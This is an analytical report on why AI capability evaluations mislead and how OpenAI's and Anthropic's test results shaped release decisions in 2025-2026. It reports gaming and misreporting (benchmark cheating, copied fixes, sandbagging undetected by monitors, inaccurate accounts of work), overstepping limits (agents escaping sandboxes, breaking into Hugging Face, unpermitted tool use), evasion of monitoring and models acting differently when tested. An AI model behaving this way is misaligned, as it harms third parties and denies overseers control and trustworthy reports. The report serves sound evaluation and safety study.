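An AI capability evaluation can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, or when evaluators give the model too little time, use faulty questions or mistake copied answers for solved problems. Some of these errors make a model look weaker than it is, and others make it look stronger. Researchers have measured the size of many of them.

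### Small budgets and weak elicitation

Evaluators limit how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a model may use on a problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this limit lowers scores. The team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them keep submitting new answers.

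| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

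Testing with the usual token budgets underestimated models' ability by about 12 points in mathematics and expert knowledge, but by almost nothing in software engineering, where evaluators already allow millions of tokens. The mathematics figure is rough, because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so an evaluator who never raises the limit may underestimate each generation by more than the last. On a separate set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to measure their full ability.

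Generous scoring explains part of these results. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's answers was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. Repeated attempts added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give such feedback, but a hacker often gets it from the attempt itself, because a break-in either works or fails.

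Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and extra training to draw out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI studies, cites evidence from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR that on some tasks the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version. OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

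### One model in two harnesses

Evaluators run a model inside a harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

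| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The gap was at least 36 points at every level of reasoning effort, and Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at any level. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

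Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing them. The Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do at its best, which matters because someone who wanted to misuse a model would choose whatever set-up worked best. Confusing the two exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with the 7.8% that ARC Prize had measured for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness. That comparison suggests Astra scored almost thirteen times as high as Sol, but in the Standard harness it scored eight times as high.

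### Tests that run out of hard tasks

An ordinary test cannot measure ability beyond what a model needs to answer every question correctly. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, has no maximum score, but it becomes very imprecise when too few of the tasks are hard for the model.

METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is not how long the model itself can keep running. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains that METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rates. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* the time horizon and *k* the steepness of the curve, the curve has the form

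P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon for a higher success rate is much shorter. With *k* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

If the longest tasks in the test take a person eight hours and *k* is 0.5, a model that completes 60% of them has a horizon of 18 hours, and one that completes 70% has a horizon of about 44 hours. With only ten such tasks, a single lucky success makes that difference.

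METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the wide interval to the model's success on some of METR's hardest tasks, and concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical accident.

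METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, though METR had to estimate how much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as Astra at about a working week and its doubling time at 3.6 months.

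### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators worry that a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly (sandbagging) or behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Each score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors.

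Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which shows that they can recognise a test but not whether they think about it unprompted. A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether it does. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reportedly saw a rise from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. These figures may understate how often models recognise tests, since a model can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six openly available models all had internal signals that distinguished tests from real use.

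It is less clear how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers inserted or removed a model's reasoning about being tested. In one experiment, this changed how often the model acted covertly, but in another it had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. The effect probably depends on the model and what the test measures.

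Most of this research concerns behaviour, where models tend to look safer when they recognise a test. None of these figures measures how many points sandbagging takes off a capability score. But evaluators already treat test recognition as a serious problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

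### Faulty and leaked test items

The best-documented faults are in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In both, a model tries to fix real problems from public software projects, and hidden tests check its code. OpenAI helped create the 500-problem Verified set in 2024 and audited it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems were found to be faulty. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

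That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%, however good it was. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a slowdown in AI progress, when the models were running into the limits of the test.

The audit also found that leaked answers had inflated scores. The problems and their solutions were public, and all the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible without inside knowledge, which account for 6 points of its score. The overestimate could be larger, because leaked answers also help with problems that a model has some chance of solving without them. The auditors were also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers,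 because they looked only at problems that o3 had tended to fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks found 200 faulty problems (27.4%), and a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, counted only problems that nobody could reasonably solve and put them at 15 to 24%.

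If the engineers are right that 34.1% of the problems are faulty, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed faulty problems amounting to at least 14% of the set. Some of these passes could come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only 9.4% of problems. The model must have passed the others by guessing or finding out what the hidden tests required.

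The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. In a study summarised by Hyrax (2026), the software company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the problems it solved. When Cursor closed off the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

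The fall of 14 points is smaller than one might expect from the 63%. Opus had looked up fixes for about 55% of all the problems but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without help, even though it had copied the answers.

### Cheating and the three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into the same difficulty in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, so it calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways (METR, 2026).

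| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure makes Sol about equal to Claude Opus 4.6. The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, which is surely an overestimate, because finding a hidden answer is different from doing a month's work. The lowest is probably an underestimate, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on SWE-Bench Pro. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

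METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. That conclusion was reasonable, although a trend is weak evidence about a model that might be an exception to it.

### Trends that results overtook

Governments and developers also need to know how fast AI is improving, and small errors in an estimated rate of growth soon become large ones. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. The British government used that figure in public, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better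 than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Task length grows eightfold in two years if it doubles every eight months, the November figure, and about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months, the February figure. A planner who relied on the November figure would therefore expect less than a quarter of the growth implied by the February one, and the newest models were ahead of both trends. AISI does not claim that a new, faster trend has begun, since two models are too few to establish one.

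Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the starting date. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method on hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports. Small token budgets may affect trends as well as scores. For its February estimate, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens. If newer models gain more from larger budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues found, the true pace could be faster than AISI estimated.

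Experts can also be wrong about which abilities will be hard for AI. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's researchers expected AI systems to need many more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even when the systems eventually solved it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

### Tests that are easier than real work

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of what people do at work. METR has listed ways in which its time-horizon tasks differ from real ones. They require no cooperation or competition with others, few involve a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. A model that could do only five-minute tasks last year and can do five-hour ones today has clearly improved, so Witkin goes too far in arguing that these differences, along with a small and biased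 sample of human testers, leave the measure with almost no meaning. But the differences are a good reason not to read a horizon of 12 hours as the ability to do 12 hours of a person's job.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed these tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the result did not surprise him.

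Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also concludes, from records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that charts used to forecast AI progress badly overstate what AI can do. It finds that the tasks models can handle are much shorter in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The data may exaggerate the gap, however, because staff who see a model improve are likely to give it harder and vaguer work, which would hold down its success rate.

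### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most careful comparison of test scores with practical results comes from biology, where governments fear that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large benefit on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models got over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet.

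*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models, with the models' safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

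The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

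Researchers and forecasters expected language models to more than double novices' success rate. They overestimated what novices could do with or without AI, and the main outcome showed no benefit from AI.

So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not rule out a benefit from AI. If language models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that someone with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

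The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. But in the DNA task the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice was unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

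Weak elicitation may explain part of the result. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. So benchmarks probably overestimate how much AI helps a beginner, but the trial may underestimate how much it would help one who could use it well. The UK government has said that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. The trial offers some support for this in growing cells, but none for the whole sequence.

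The participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available to them only on day 28. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to those models used by those novices, and the models on sale by the end of 2026 are several generations newer.

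## How AI developers' evaluations have fed release decisions

Developers can rarely wait for a study as careful as the biology trial, because newer models are usually on sale before such a study ends. They have to use their own tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, who can use it, and when.

### From a test result to a decision

Most leading developers have published policies for making release decisions. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers typically promise to draw out a model's full abilities, to test at set times such as before deployment, and to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. They also expect to revise the policies periodically.

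Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical, the higher of the two levels, needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

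A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can train it to refuse certain requests and add filters to block them. The developer can release the model in stages and watch for misuse before each step, or limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. It can also pause training or release. Developers usually combine several of these measures.

"Sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the framework not "much of a commitment" for this reason, and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. In November 2026 OpenAI added detail, describing one safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe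 enough for a particular use.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first withheld a language model over safety fears in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI initially published a version about a twelfth of the full size, then larger versions in May and August and the whole model in November. It had little direct evidence of danger and said it was not sure that withholding the model was right.

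In August, two computer scientists from Brown University built their own copy of GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, the full model's text had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public.

OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger, and after August the delay could not have stopped anyone with $50,000 to spend. But the delay did little harm, and each stage gave OpenAI evidence for deciding on the next. The order of the steps mattered because OpenAI could not take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) after publishing them.

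### Two models that developers could not rule safe

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which it had never used before. They included filters for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and limits on outgoing data to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic's policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

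In a small trial, people who used Anthropic's Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model reached the danger level, but it judged the result too close to that level to dismiss. It said it could no longer rule out the risk as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI followed similar reasoning two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. It rated the agent High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already set out its preparations for a High rating in biology in June.

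Both companies had changed what they needed to prove. Weak tests will lead a developer to release too freely if it waits for proof of danger, and to add unneeded safeguards more often if it demands proof of safety.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best later evidence on these two decisions, because its participants used models of the same generation. Its results count against a large benefit for novices but don't rule out a moderate one, and it did not include trained biologists. The precautions still look reasonable, since both companies released their products anyway and the main drawback was that the filters blocked some users' harmless biology questions.

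### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, including Apple. MacRumors (2026) attributes the restriction to the model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities as well as find them. AISI's hacking tests, in which Mythos Preview performed above the trend, support Anthropic's view of this ability. It is harder to know whether the restriction prevented any attacks.

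At about the same time, OpenAI chose to give more people access to its own hacking model. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes a programme with several levels of identity checks, which OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only users at the highest level could get GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Adding users raises the risk even if the vetting is good. Suppose each approved user has a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the model or letting someone steal access to it. The chance of at least one such failure is 0.5% with 50 users and 39% with 5,000. But a small programme leaves out most of the people who maintain the world's software. Defenders may also need time more than tools. Apple, for example, recently limited submissions to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because it was struggling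 with the number of reports.

Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* mentions an unnamed Claude model that Anthropic withheld because of its skill at finding software flaws, then released in another version months later. If that model is Mythos, Anthropic did not keep the restriction for long.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI misjudged how several of its models would behave during hacking evaluations, which it was running to measure their abilities and decide what safeguards they would need. The AI agents being tested escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

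OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, or sandbox, and believed it was secure, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products, because they can stop a model from trying a task and so hide its full ability. It later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure in such tests, which means a capability evaluation can be more dangerous than the release it is meant to inform.

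The test's difficulty made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. When agents were stuck, some looked for the answers on other organisations' systems and shared what they found. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An ordinary test score would have counted these agents as failing while they were showing how much they could do.

OpenAI had evidence that could have corrected its view. In late May, one of its teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know what this meant. They repaired the affected service and restarted the evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about a week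 after the break-in.

The company then replayed the records through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the replay was an easier test than detecting a new kind of attack would be.

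Anthropic made the same mistake and found that Claude had done something similar. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also added permanent monitoring, which it estimated uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

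### GPT-6 Astra, from possible to Critical

While still dealing with the breach, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests and experts' opinions that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this within a day, on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

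The Astra assessment was only part of the reason for the slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the breach and the signs about Astra, but it later linked the two-week training pause to the breach. The assessment more clearly explains why OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security standard.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected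 operating system from an ordinary user account.

The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while OpenAI's published examples concern browsers and one operating system. Generalizing from these examples is reasonable because they are among the best-defended programs in wide use, but OpenAI still had to judge that the ability would carry over to other systems. OpenAI's own later assessment supported its precaution of 7 August.

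The rating changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release. OpenAI had said in August that it would eventually release the model, and did so on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

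The case for releasing a Critical model depended on its safeguards and its behaviour. OpenAI's results compare well with those for Sol, but AISI's simulations suggest the opposite. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* outlines those simulations, and The Next Web's September article on them gives the figures in the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
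| OpenAI: refused forbidden hacking requests | 59% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI: tried to attack the test's surroundings instead of solving the task | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but it would not by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Repeated attempts are not independent in practice, and OpenAI also filters requests and monitors suspicious accounts, so the risk should be lower than that.

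The last two rows conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it tries. OpenAI had also designed its test around the Hugging Face breach and trained Astra to respect restrictions, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct better than other kinds. The AISI result gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's count of zero would hold in unfamiliar situations. But AISI tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so its result does not measure the risk from the public product.

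OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than Sol's. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Deliberate failure would only hide ability, so this finding does not cast doubt on the Critical rating, but it makes low scores in other areas less reassuring.

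### A second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training because of a configuration error. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, OpenAI had improved its detection much more than its response.

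OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and used the pause to have teams of agents attack its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which it then repaired. Under the decision rule, OpenAI had accepted a delay to get more information before acting, and the information showed that it had again been too confident in the environment.

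| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face breach | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach and the signs about Astra | 28 August |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical rating | Gradually, as each project met the standard |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The incident of 20 September | 1 October |

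Outsiders have confirmed only part of this repair work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the patches.

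In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, more because of how the model behaved than what it could do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes used outside tools without permission, even when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar".

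The two faults may have had the same cause. OpenAI had been trying to make its models less likely to give up on hard tasks, and a model that persists through obstacles may treat a restriction as another one. OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and planned to look for the cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The problem may well be milder in GPT-6.2, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company fixed it or accepted more of it, because OpenAI has not published a pass mark.

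GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal behaviour scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. His inference is sound if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

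### Restraint that depends on rivals

Each of these decisions gives competitors time to catch up, and both companies have written this into their policies. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if its models became more powerful than its safety procedures could handle. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An appendix sets out Anthropic's commitments related to competitors, and it remains in the July 2026 version.

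OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

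*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, sets out Anthropic's two main arguments for revising its policy. The first is that the danger depends on what all leading developers do. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful may take the lead, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The second is that the old policy rewarded dishonest assessment, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could bring expensive safeguards or a pause.

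The second argument describes a real problem, but the new rule creates a similar one. It lets a company continue if it has no significant lead, which gives the company a reason to conclude that its rivals are strong. Even an honest overestimate of a rival would lift the restraint. Similarly, a leader in the race models cuts safety needlessly when it wrongly believes the race is close.

A clause like Anthropic's also binds no one in a close race. If three companies are nearly level and each will pause only if it has a significant lead, none has to pause, however dangerous their models are. Supporters can answer that an unconditional promise would not have survived such a race, and that Anthropic had always said it might change its policy if rivals did not make similar promises. That is a fair point about how much the old commitment was worth, though many readers had taken it as firm.

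OpenAI's clause is easier to check because it depends on a rival's public actions. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see which of several secretive companies is ahead. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because small increases can add up. If four companies relax their safeguards in turn and each raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 22%, even though each company may have judged its own increase too small to matter. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

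The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against the collective action argument that no company can slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. But one of OpenAI's training pauses lasted two weeks and another 11 days, though the hold on its largest run was longer. Anthropic later delayed training its next model for a planned six weeks. The collective action argument is about much longer pauses, which no leading developer has yet tried on its own.

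### The costs of erring either way

When a developer overestimates a model's danger, it pays for monitoring and loses time, and its customers are affected too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. When a developer underestimates the danger, much of the harm falls on third parties who never agreed to the risk, such as Hugging Face and the Australian agencies whose systems an OpenAI agent entered in June. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to take too much risk, even if its capability assessment is accurate.

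A developer can correct an overestimate of a model's capabilities more easily than an underestimate. It can release a model it has held back or loosen a filter that blocks too much. After underestimating a model, it can restrict online access, but it cannot undo an attack or recover published weights. This favours caution when the evidence is thin, provided that the developer keeps testing and relaxes the restrictions when the results allow.

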